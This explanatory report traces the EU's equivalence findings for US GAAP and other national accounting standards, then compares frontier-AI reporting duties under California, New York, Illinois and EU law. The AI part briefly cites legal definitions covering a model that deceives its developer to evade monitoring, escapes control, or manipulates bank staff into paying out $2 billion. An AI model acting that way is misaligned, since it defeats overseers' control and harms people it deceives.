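The table shows some of the differences between US GAAP and IFRS. The last column comes from an update in CESR's December 2007 consultation paper (CESR, 2007).

| Subject | IFRS | US GAAP | CESR's proposal in 2005 | Position in September 2007 |
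|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose entities, set up to hold particular assets or debts | In the group accounts if the company controls them | Some could stay out | Supplementary statement | Long-term FASB project; IASB discussion paper due in 2008 |
| Development costs | An asset, if they meet certain criteria | Usually an immediate cost | Disclosure B | Staff research |
| Test for writing down an asset | Based on the present value of future cash | Starts from future cash without discounting | Disclosure B | On neither board's agenda |
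| Reversal of a write-down | Generally possible | Forbidden | Disclosure A | On neither board's agenda |
| Outside shareholders' stake in a newly acquired company | Fair value | Historical cost | Disclosure A | New standards from both boards due by the end of 2007 |

For the factory, Disclosure B would have shown investors one line of a reconciliation: profit was $20 million lower under IFRS, or $15 million lower after tax at 25 per cent. CESR rejected a full reconciliation because academic research suggested that markets usually price information well once companies disclose it. It also stressed that companies would not have to keep two sets of accounts.

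This was a smaller concession than it sounds. Up to nine US GAAP subjects required Disclosure B, and the machinery maker could calculate the $20 million only by applying the IFRS test to its factory. Mondaq's *Equivalence of US GAAP with IAS/IFRS*, a legal commentary on the draft advice, pointed out that an American issuer would have needed a range of additional disclosures, supported by auditors' opinions, before it could claim equivalence, although US GAAP seemed at first sight to have passed as a whole.

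CESR warned that standards alone do not protect investors, who also depend on auditors and regulators. It assumed that these safeguards worked in all three countries. It based its description of American enforcement on what the Americans had told it and did not assess how effective that enforcement was.

### Why the extra disclosures disappeared

By December 2007, CESR had abandoned the extra disclosures. It now recommended that the Commission find US GAAP equivalent without them.

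CESR thought a list of differences would soon be out of date because the FASB and the IASB were writing new standards together. It also doubted that it could say in general how much a difference mattered. The write-down test, for example, might be crucial for a steelmaker but irrelevant to a consultancy.

Some market participants also argued that the disclosures might be unlawful, because the directives gave regulators no power to demand anything more once the EU had found a standard equivalent. Audit firms doubted that they could vouch for figures outside US GAAP.

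CESR also pointed to the SEC, which had voted a few weeks earlier to accept IFRS accounts without requiring any specific level of convergence. CESR called this approach "holistic" and took a similar one, accepting remaining differences as long as the standard-setters had a sensible long-term programme for dealing with them and were actively working on it. ICMA and SIFMA, two securities industry trade associations, supported CESR's approach. Their members earn fees from selling securities, so they had an interest in easier access for foreign issuers.

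CESR's conclusion went further than its evidence supported. It wrote that the two boards were addressing all the main differences, but according to its own table neither board had the write-down rules on its agenda. The Commission had told CESR in 2004 to ignore convergence, but three years later a forecast of convergence was the main argument for equivalence. CESR also offered no new evidence on whether investors made the same decisions under both standards, which was uncertain given the large gaps in equity that Kim, Li and Li found in the 2006 accounts.

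To keep the finding up to date, CESR had also proposed in May 2007 that the standard-setter of an equivalent country send the Commission an assessment of every new standard it had not issued jointly with the IASB. The Commission left this out of its regulation. CESR concluded that the EU might decide on equivalence once and then rely on the standard-setters to keep their rules similar.

### What each side told the other

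The EU and the SEC were talking well before either made its decision. On 22 April 2005, Charlie McCreevy, the European commissioner for the internal market, met the SEC's chairman, William Donaldson, to discuss the roadmap for ending the American reconciliation requirement. CESR welcomed the roadmap in its advice two months later.

In London in March 2007, Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, warned that it would be "counter-productive" for the EU to introduce its own reconciliation requirement (Atkins 2007, *Remarks at the Royal Society of Arts*). The EU would in effect be calling the two standards unequal just as the SEC hoped to find them equivalent. In Dublin he added that it would be difficult for the SEC to "disagree with our friends", according to IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner discusses IFRS-US GAAP reconciliation* (2007). He credited McCreevy's leadership for the EU's two-year extension,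 which he thought had helped the SEC move towards dropping its own requirement.

In April 2007 the presidents of the European Council, the European Commission and the United States agreed to promote the recognition of IFRS and US GAAP in both the EU and the United States, without reconciliation, by 2009 or sooner. A month later Atkins (2007), in *Remarks Before the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants*, described the goal as "mutual recognition" of the two standards by the SEC and the EU.

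The SEC acted first, deciding in November 2007 to accept IFRS. The European Commission adopted its equivalence regulation five weeks later. Under the regulation's preamble, an equivalence decision would have to ensure that EU companies could use the EU's version of IFRS in the other country, but the equivalence test in Article 2 does not include this condition.

### The decision of December 2008

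CESR (2008) published its final advice on 31 March, and the European Commission's staff endorsed it three weeks later in the *Report on convergence between International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) and third country national GAAPs* (2008). The staff acknowledged that the boards had not finished their work on special-purpose entities, write-downs or development costs. They also accepted that the boards were aiming to agree on principles and would leave many details different. For the United States, Japan and China, the staff considered how far the standards had converged and whether the country made European companies reconcile their accounts to its own standards.

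The European Commission found US GAAP equivalent in its *Commission Decision of 12 December 2008* (2008). From 1 January 2009, foreign issuers could use US GAAP or Japanese GAAP in their annual and half-yearly group accounts. They could also use the IASB's own version of IFRS if they explicitly stated that they complied with it. A companion act, *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1289/2008* (2008), dealt with prospectuses.

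The Commission gave two reasons for accepting US GAAP. The FASB and the IASB had resolved many major differences between their standards, and the SEC no longer required a reconciliation from European companies that used the IASB's IFRS. The Commission gave similar reasons for accepting Japan's standards. Japan's standard-setter had agreed with the IASB to remove the major differences by 2008 and the rest by the end of 2011, and Japan did not require a reconciliation from European companies.

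### Technical finding or bargain?

The EU had technical grounds for treating US GAAP as equivalent. CESR, the committee of European securities regulators, had judged it equivalent as a whole in 2005, more than two years before the SEC voted to accept IFRS, and had reached the same view of Canadian and Japanese standards. The FASB and the IASB, which set US GAAP and IFRS, had since issued new standards on mergers. Some investors in Europe already knew US GAAP from the American companies listed there.

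But the test in Article 2 was about investors, so it doesn't explain why the EU cared how the SEC treated European companies. The reciprocity condition protected European issuers. A shareholder in Frankfurt finds the machinery maker's accounts equally useful whether or not a German company has to reconcile its own accounts to US GAAP in New York.

The EU also settled for slightly less than it had asked for, because companies that used its carve-out for hedges still had to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP. According to the European Commission, this affected one EU company. The Commission accepted US GAAP as equivalent anyway and said it would keep pressing for an end to the remaining requirement.

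The EU's finding looks like a bargain with a respectable technical basis. CESR's work made it defensible, and the exchange with the SEC probably determined its timing and helped to free it of extra conditions. This is an inference from public statements. Neither authority signed a contract, and nobody can know what the EU would have done if the SEC had kept its reconciliation requirement.

The finding has no expiry date, and it has outlasted the convergence programme that helped to justify it. But the 2008 decision requires the Commission to report quickly to the EU's member states and Parliament if another country makes European companies reconcile their accounts again. If the SEC ever acted on the warning Atkins gave in 2025, the EU could reconsider its exemption for American companies.

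### Temporary acceptance

The Commission allowed the temporary use of accounting standards from countries that were still changing them. A country's standard-setter had to promise publicly, before 30 June 2008, to converge with IFRS or adopt it before the end of 2011. A promise to converge also needed a comprehensive programme with the resources to finish on time, and a promise to adopt needed effective measures to carry it out. The Commission had to keep checking the convergence programmes and amend the permission if a country stopped meeting the conditions.

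The European Commission gave this permission to China, Canada, South Korea and India in 2008. In its press release, it called all six countries' standards equivalent, but its decision allowed companies to use these four countries' standards only for a limited period. The Commission put off any final finding on converging standards until someone had assessed how companies and auditors applied them.

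| Country | Plan | Decision of 2008 | Act of 2012 | Acts of 2015 | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Converge through joint work with the IASB | Equivalent from 2009 | – | – | Equivalent |
| Japan | Remove remaining differences by the end of 2011 | Equivalent from 2009 | – | – | Equivalent |
| China | Continue converging | Allowed for years starting before 2012 | Equivalent from 2012 | – | Equivalent |
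| Canada | Adopt IFRS by the end of 2011 | Allowed for years starting before 2012 | Equivalent from 2012 | – | Equivalent |
| South Korea | Adopt IFRS by the end of 2011 | Allowed for years starting before 2012 | Equivalent from 2012 | – | Equivalent |
| India | Adopt IFRS by the end of 2011 | Allowed for years starting before 2012 | Extended to years starting before 2015 | Extended to years starting before 1 April 2016 | Permission expired |

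China had to wait even though its standards were closer to IFRS on paper than US GAAP was. It had derived them from IFRS, and CESR found them substantially similar. But about 1,400 listed companies had started using them only in January 2007, so nobody yet knew how well they worked in practice. US GAAP had a long record, so it was reasonable to treat the two differently.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 11 April 2012* (2012) upgraded three of the four countries. Canada and South Korea had kept their promises, and IFRS was now the national standard for their listed companies, so equivalence meant little for them. China kept its own standards but had incorporated all the IASB's current standards into them by October 2010. After an on-site investigation in January 2011, ESMA reported that the convergence was satisfactory.

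The EU's deadline probably didn't cause much of this. Canada had announced its plan in January 2006 and South Korea in March 2007, before the Commission adopted the mechanism. The permission mainly spared companies from restating their accounts for a few years, and it let the Commission see the new standards in use before deciding.

### What happened when India missed its date

India made its promise in July 2007. The trade magazine The Accountant reported that CESR's consultation on whether to accept Indian accounts drew no comments. This suggests that few people outside India had strong views on the question.

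ESMA also visited India in January 2011. It found several differences from IFRS, and the timetable for removing them was uncertain. The Commission extended the permission by three years, though it could have let it lapse. IAS Plus' *European Commission prolongs equivalence mechanism for third-country GAAPs* (2012) quotes its general explanation that countries which had made "important progress" needed more time.

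India missed the new date too. In October 2014 ESMA reported that differences remained and could be significant in practice. Three months later the Indian government announced that all listed companies would have to use converged standards for financial periods starting on or after 1 April 2016. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/1604* (2015) and two related acts extended the permission to that date, though the Commission still had doubts about India's timetable and enforcement.

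Both extensions came after the previous permission had run out. The second appeared in the EU's official journal in late September 2015 and applied from 1 January that year, so for almost nine months the law did not allow Indian accounts for the new financial year. The Commission backdated the extension so that Indian companies would not risk having to reconcile their accounts.

The episode shows why such a deadline is hard to enforce. Refusing an extension would have hurt Indian companies listed in Europe, which had no control over when their government changed the standards, and would have put only indirect pressure on the Indian authorities who decided the timing.

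The European Commission did not extend its acceptance of Indian standards a third time. The consolidated text of its 2008 decision, dated 1 January 2015 and still in force in July 2026, allows them only for financial years starting before 1 April 2016. A 2019 regulation replaced the prospectus rules that the companion acts had amended, but the 2008 decision still governs annual and half-yearly reports. The Commission has not added India's converged standards to the list, so an Indian company that must file group accounts in the EU now needs to use IFRS or another standard the EU recognises.

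## What must frontier AI developers report, and to whom?

Three American states and the European Union now have laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report on the models' dangers. The states rely mainly on short public reports. In the EU, a developer that follows the official code of practice sends the regulator a much longer report and may publish only a summary.

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended act applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315,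 which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The three laws share a structure and much of their wording.

In the EU, developers' reporting duties come from the AI Act. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

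### Which developers have to report

Lawmakers chose the amount of computing used in training as their test because a developer could apply it before knowing how dangerous its model was. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later training by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois use the same figure.

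State laws place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as two companies the Illinois law covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a business that only uses or hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

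The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's rules but not the states'. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter said they had drafted it for only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to narrow the rules' scope.

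A developer can be subject to reporting laws outside its home country. New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a French developer that offers a large enough model there must write the New York report as well as the European one.

### The duties side by side

Each regime has three main kinds of document. A framework is a standing description of how the company tests its models for serious dangers and what it does about them. A model report covers one model, and is called a transparency report in the states and a Safety and Security Model Report in the Code. In an incident report, the company tells an authority that something has gone wrong. In the table, "release" means making the model available to outsiders. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

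| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Presumption above 10²⁵ |
| Framework | Large developers publish it and review it yearly | Same | Same | AI Office gets it within five business days of company approval; yearly assessment |
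| Model report | Public, by release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | AI Office gets it by release; public summary if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal requirements | Same | Same | In the AI Office's copy of the model report, only what national security law requires |
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
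| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Outside check | Company describes its use of outside assessors | Same | Same, plus a yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluators, or a justification for having none |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

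All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

### What goes into a framework

The state laws require the framework to cover ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades the staff's oversight.

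These subjects all concern "catastrophic risk", which the states define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

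A company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law requires it to comply with them. Two developers can therefore obey the law with very different limits, much as two mining companies can treat the same drilling costs differently under IFRS. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York requires slightly more than California, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

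The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to state and justify its criteria for accepting a risk. It also calls for a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached.

### What goes into a model report

Every frontier developer must give in its state transparency report its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outsiders took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework.

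The developer can put all this information in a system card or model card, which developers commonly publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. California's legislature found that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information.

A hypothetical example shows how much further the Code goes. A developer tests whether its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Without safeguards, the model answers 40 of 100 questions usefully, while trained virologists answer 55. The release version, which refuses most such requests, answers 2. The developer's framework sets the danger threshold at 50.

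In the American report, the developer could probably write that it tested for biological risk, that the model stayed below the threshold, and that an outside laboratory took part. In the European one it would have to give:

- all the relevant results, the way it ran and scored the test, and the comparison with the virologists;
- how it tried to bring out the model's full ability, since a half-hearted test can make a model look safer than it is;
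- at least five randomly chosen questions from the test, with the model's answers;
- a detailed argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail, such as giving the model access to new laboratory software.

Those samples and conditions give the AI Office some basis for disagreeing with the developer. Readers of the American summary mostly have to trust the developer, unless it chooses to publish more.

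The European report also covers the model's design and training, the principles it is meant to follow, and the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. The developer must describe its security measures and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Much of this would interest competitors and thieves, which helps explain why, under the Code, the full report goes to a regulator and the developer can cut sensitive material from the public version.

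The regimes also differ on which dangers to assess. The Code always requires developers to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three overlap heavily with the American definition of catastrophic risk, which omits manipulation. The Code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A developer that assessed only the risks in the American definition would have gaps in its European report.

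### When the report is due, and when it needs updating

In all four jurisdictions, the model report is due by the time of release. The Code lets a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

The rules differ more after a model's release. If a developer releases a model on 1 March 2028 and it remains one of the company's most capable, the Code generally requires an updated report by 1 September. The developer must update the report sooner if something substantially weakens its safety argument, such as a serious incident or a better testing method. If it is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before putting the changed version on the market.

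The states require a new report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version. Each developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. A developer that improves its model in small steps might therefore go a long time without publishing another report, even if the steps add up to a large change.

Large developers must also send the states a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. The Code's Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market, although the developer must assess risks throughout development.

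### Incidents that one authority hears about and another doesn't

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights, but nobody has been harmed yet. The Code requires the developer to report such a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. The state laws count the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might not have to file an incident report with California, New York or Illinois.

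The states require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The Code ties its deadlines to actual harms and security breaches, so a deception that involves neither might lead only to an updated Model Report.

Even when a developer must report the same event to every regulator, the deadlines differ. If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe it happened. The Code allows ten days and California allows fifteen. For serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the Code allows only two days. It also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and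 a final report within 60 days after that.

The state agencies keep individual incident reports out of public records and publish only an annual summary of anonymous, combined information. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027.

### Who checks the reports

No regulator has to approve these model reports before the model goes on sale, and in the states no agency has to read them. State laws require officials to review incident reports, but companies post transparency reports on their own websites, where researchers, journalists and the attorney general's staff can look for problems. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets New York's office require more information, including copies of the frameworks.

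California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and require large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act has no such provisions.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than any other state's law. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state.

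The auditor has to decide whether the company substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports, not whether the model is safe. A company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework, just as a company can get a clean audit opinion and still be a bad investment. But the same section forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a careful auditor would presumably have to compare at least some published claims with the test records, though the law doesn't specify how many claims to check.

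The AI Office is in a better position than the state agencies because it receives the full report and can ask for more samples. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It is less clear whether the office has enough staff to use these powers well. In 2025 the Code's chairs recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and changing the hiring rules so that it could compete for technical experts.

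### What happens if a report is false or missing

All three states forbid a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so an honest mistake in a difficult test does not necessarily break the law.

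Only a state's attorney general can seek the main penalties, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish the basic report but doesn't face these fines for failing to do so. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on breaches of their acts, though all three laws preserve rights under other laws.

The amounts are small for the companies involved. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of a year's sales, although several violations could add up. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission could fine the same company up to $600 million, or 3 per cent of sales, for breaching its duties or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026.

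New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. Each must file a statement naming its owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

### Is there a federal duty?

In the United States, the reporting duties come from state law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report and cannot displace the state laws.

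Congress could displace these state laws by statute, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. By its terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter to companies that supply models to the military.

California and Illinois have already used the same power over their own local governments. California overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A developer may therefore have to comply with both states' laws, but not with additional city rules in San Francisco or Chicago.

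## How would one jurisdiction accept another's model report?

Suppose a French developer has written a full Model Report under the EU Code and wants to use it in California, where the company is large enough to face the heaviest duties. No Californian agency has to approve a transparency report before a model's release. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) also lets a developer publish the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card.

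The developer could therefore use its European report in California today, without any agreement between the state and the EU, if it published the report and the report contained everything on California's list. Following the Code doesn't guarantee that it will meet either condition.

### The European report against California's list

The table compares the transparency report contents listed in subdivision (c) of California's statute with what the Code by Samwald and colleagues requires in a Model Report. "Met" means the Code requires the information. A developer may include more than the Code requires.

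| California's transparency report | Model Report under the Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website, (1)(A) | No such item | Missing |
| A way for people to contact the developer, (1)(B) | No such item | Missing |
| Release date, (1)(C) | No such item | Missing |
| Languages, (1)(D) | No such item | Missing |
| Kinds of output, (1)(E) | General description of capabilities, Measure 7.1 | In part |
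| Intended uses, (1)(F) | Past and expected uses, Measure 7.1 | Met |
| General restrictions on use, (1)(G) | Topics the model should refuse, Measure 7.1 | In part |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments, (2)(A) | Detailed assessment of systemic risks, Measures 7.2 and 7.3 | In part |
| Results of those assessments, (2)(B) | All relevant test results, Measure 7.3 | Met, for the risks assessed |
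| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement, (2)(C) | Their access and available reports, or a justification for having none, Measures 7.3 and 7.4 | Met |
| Other steps taken under the framework, (2)(D) | Safeguards, security and the decision to go ahead, Measures 7.2 and 7.3 | In part |

An employee could add the four missing items in a few minutes, but filling the gap in the risk assessment would take more work. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale theft or extortion by a model that acts without meaningful human supervision. Suppose a criminal tells a model to impersonate a bank's suppliers, then leaves it alone while it talks the bank's staff into paying out $2 billion. The model is still doing what its user wanted, and it hasn't hacked anything. A European assessment might cover this under manipulation or in the Code's general search for other risks, but the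 Code doesn't name it.

Publication is the larger problem, because the Code doesn't always require even a public summary. A developer can skip the summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which is roughly one that scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant tests and raises no materially different dangers. If the French developer followed its main model with a cheaper, weaker one, it might publish nothing in Europe. California would still require a transparency report if the cheaper model was a new frontier model.

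California is stricter about redactions too. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the original text for five years. The Code lets a developer remove sensitive material from the public summary without explaining each removal.

The developer also can't use the Code's extra 15 business days in California, which requires a summary of test results by the day of release. The interim report the developer would send to Brussels contains its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risks, but not the full test results.

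### The framework behind the report

California's summaries must describe assessments that the developer made under its published framework, so the developer needs that document as well. The Code also requires a framework. The numbers in the left column come from subdivision (a) of the California statute.

| California's framework | Framework under the Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Must be state of the art, but has no item on standards, Measure 1.1 | In part |
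| 2. Danger thresholds | Risk tiers, with reasons, Measures 1.1 and 4.1 | Met |
| 3. Safeguards | Safeguards needed at each tier, Measure 1.1 | Met |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Criteria for going ahead with development, release or use, Measures 1.1 and 4.2 | Met |
| 5. Outside assessors | Only a general description of risk processes, Measure 1.1 | In part |
| 6. Updates, and when a modified model needs a new report | Update process, but no test for "substantially modified", Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | In part |
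| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Security measures, except for models weaker than one whose weights are public, Measure 1.1 and Commitment 6 | In part |
| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | Incident processes, with a different definition of an incident, Measure 1.2 and Commitment 9 | In part |
| 9. Internal governance | Who is responsible for which risks, Measures 1.1 and 8.1 | Met |
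| 10. Risks from internal use | Covers the developer's own use, but not as a separate subject, Measures 1.1 and 4.2 | In part |

The gaps are all partial, and a few added paragraphs would probably close them. As with the report, the developer might have published only a summary of the framework in Europe, whereas California requires it to publish the framework itself, with any permitted redactions.

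Neither document covers the developer's duties to send California confidential summaries on internal use and to report critical safety incidents, so the developer must still do both. A European Model Report can't replace the summaries or the incident reports, because the developer writes it around a model's release.

### A Californian report in Brussels

The reverse exchange would work badly. A Californian report only summarises the developer's risk work. To use it in Brussels, the developer would have to add at least the full safety argument, the evidence behind it and an assessment of harmful manipulation. This supplement would be much longer than the report.

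The developer could still reuse some of the work. Under the Code, it doesn't have to repeat an earlier risk assessment that is still appropriate, so a biological test it ran for California could count in Europe if it was rigorous enough. But the developer would have to write the test up in far more detail.

A developer couldn't normally use a model assessed only for California as the benchmark for showing that another model is "similarly safe or safer". Unless the benchmark model was on the market before the Code was published, it must have been through the full European assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report.

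### Three illustrative filings

The designs in this table are hypothetical. They apply three of the securities methods to the French developer's case.

| | Wraparound | Shared template | Equivalence finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Public version of the European report under a Californian cover sheet | One report that follows a list both authorities have adopted | European report that relies on a biological test run under a recognised American protocol |
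| Who is eligible | Large developers that have given the AI Office a complete report on the same version of the model | Any developer that has to report under either law | Developers that followed the protocol without changes |
| Who reviews it | The AI Office; California's attorney general can investigate | Each authority, under its own powers | The AI Office, which studies the protocol once and can still ask for samples |
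| What is added | California's missing items, extra risks and reasons for redactions | Local items, such as manipulation for the EU | The rest of the Model Report |
| What stays public | Framework, cover sheet and risk summaries | A common core; a confidential annex goes to the AI Office | The protocol's name and a summary of the result, but not dangerous test questions |
| Who is liable for false statements | The developer, under both laws | The developer, under each law that applies | The developer, including for a false claim to have followed the protocol |

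#### The wraparound

The developer would attach a cover sheet to a public version of its European report. The sheet would contain:

- its website, contact details, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output and the restrictions on use;
- a short assessment of large-scale theft, extortion or violence by a model acting without supervision;
- the nature of each redaction and the reason for it;
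- a link to the published framework and a list of the steps taken under it;
- a warning that the developer wrote the report under European rules and that neither authority has approved the model.

California already accepts reports that are part of larger documents, so a formal wraparound would mainly give the developer certainty. The state could promise, as the SEC did for Canadian prospectuses, that a developer that follows the Code in good faith has met California's requirements on the subjects the Code covers. The legislature would probably have to make that promise, because the statute gives no agency the power to accept foreign reports.

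The public version could be much shorter than the one submitted to the AI Office in Brussels. In the last section's biological test, for example, the model scored 40 without safeguards, against a danger threshold of 50. The developer could publish both numbers and keep the questions and answers confidential. If the developer knew that the real score was 60, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the European Commission could act separately on the false report submitted in Brussels. The developer could not defend itself in California by showing that the AI Office had received the same figure without objecting.

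California would depend on the AI Office to read the confidential part. To reduce that dependence, the state could let developers use the cover sheet only if they agree to give the attorney general the full report on request. That would resemble Form F-X, in which Canadian companies agree to help SEC staff with inquiries.

#### The shared template

With a template, California wouldn't have to rely on the AI Office. The two authorities would agree on a public core and adopt the same text in their own rules. California's list is a natural starting point for the core, since the Code already covers the list's harder items at least in part. The samples, security details and development plans would go into a confidential annex for the AI Office.

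Each jurisdiction could keep its own additions. The EU would add manipulation, and Illinois would keep its requirement for machine-readable summaries. The authorities would probably let each developer set its own danger thresholds, much as IOSCO left accounting standards out of its template. Every report would then have the same headings, but "below the threshold" could mean something different in each.

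#### The equivalence finding

California has little reason to make an equivalence finding for methods of risk assessment. It lets developers choose their own methods, so an assessment under the European method already qualifies. The finding would be useful in the EU, because the Code sets standards for tests.

For example, the AI Office could study an American protocol for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It would check whether the protocol brings out the model's full ability, uses a fair comparison with human experts and supports the same release decision as a test designed for the Code. The last criterion is adapted from the EU's test for accounting standards, which is whether investors would make the same decisions under either set.

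If the AI Office found the protocol equivalent, a developer could run the test once and use the result in both places. An outside evaluator would confirm that the developer had followed the protocol exactly, much as an auditor confirms that a company has used the IASB's own version of IFRS. This design covers less than the other two, but it might save more work, because designing and running a demanding test can take much longer than filling in a cover sheet.

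### Substitution clauses in state law

California's law already has a procedure for accepting another government's rules, but only federal rules and only for incident reports. According to the text of § 22757.13 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, it works in four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. Its standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
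2. A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the office.
3. The developer then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it breaks Californian law.
4. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

The SEC took much the same approach in 1991, when it treated Canadian disclosure requirements as its own. The host jurisdiction adopts another authority's rule and keeps the power to punish violations. Because the clause also covers guidance documents, California could designate a voluntary federal standard, which would then bind any developer that chose it.

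A federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require developers to send reports to California. The state's annual summary covers only incidents that its own office has reviewed, so a developer using the federal route might not appear in it. New York's version avoids this problem; Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that developers using the federal route must send the state copies of their federal reports. As in California, a developer that declares its intent to meet the federal standard and then fails to do so violates the state act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

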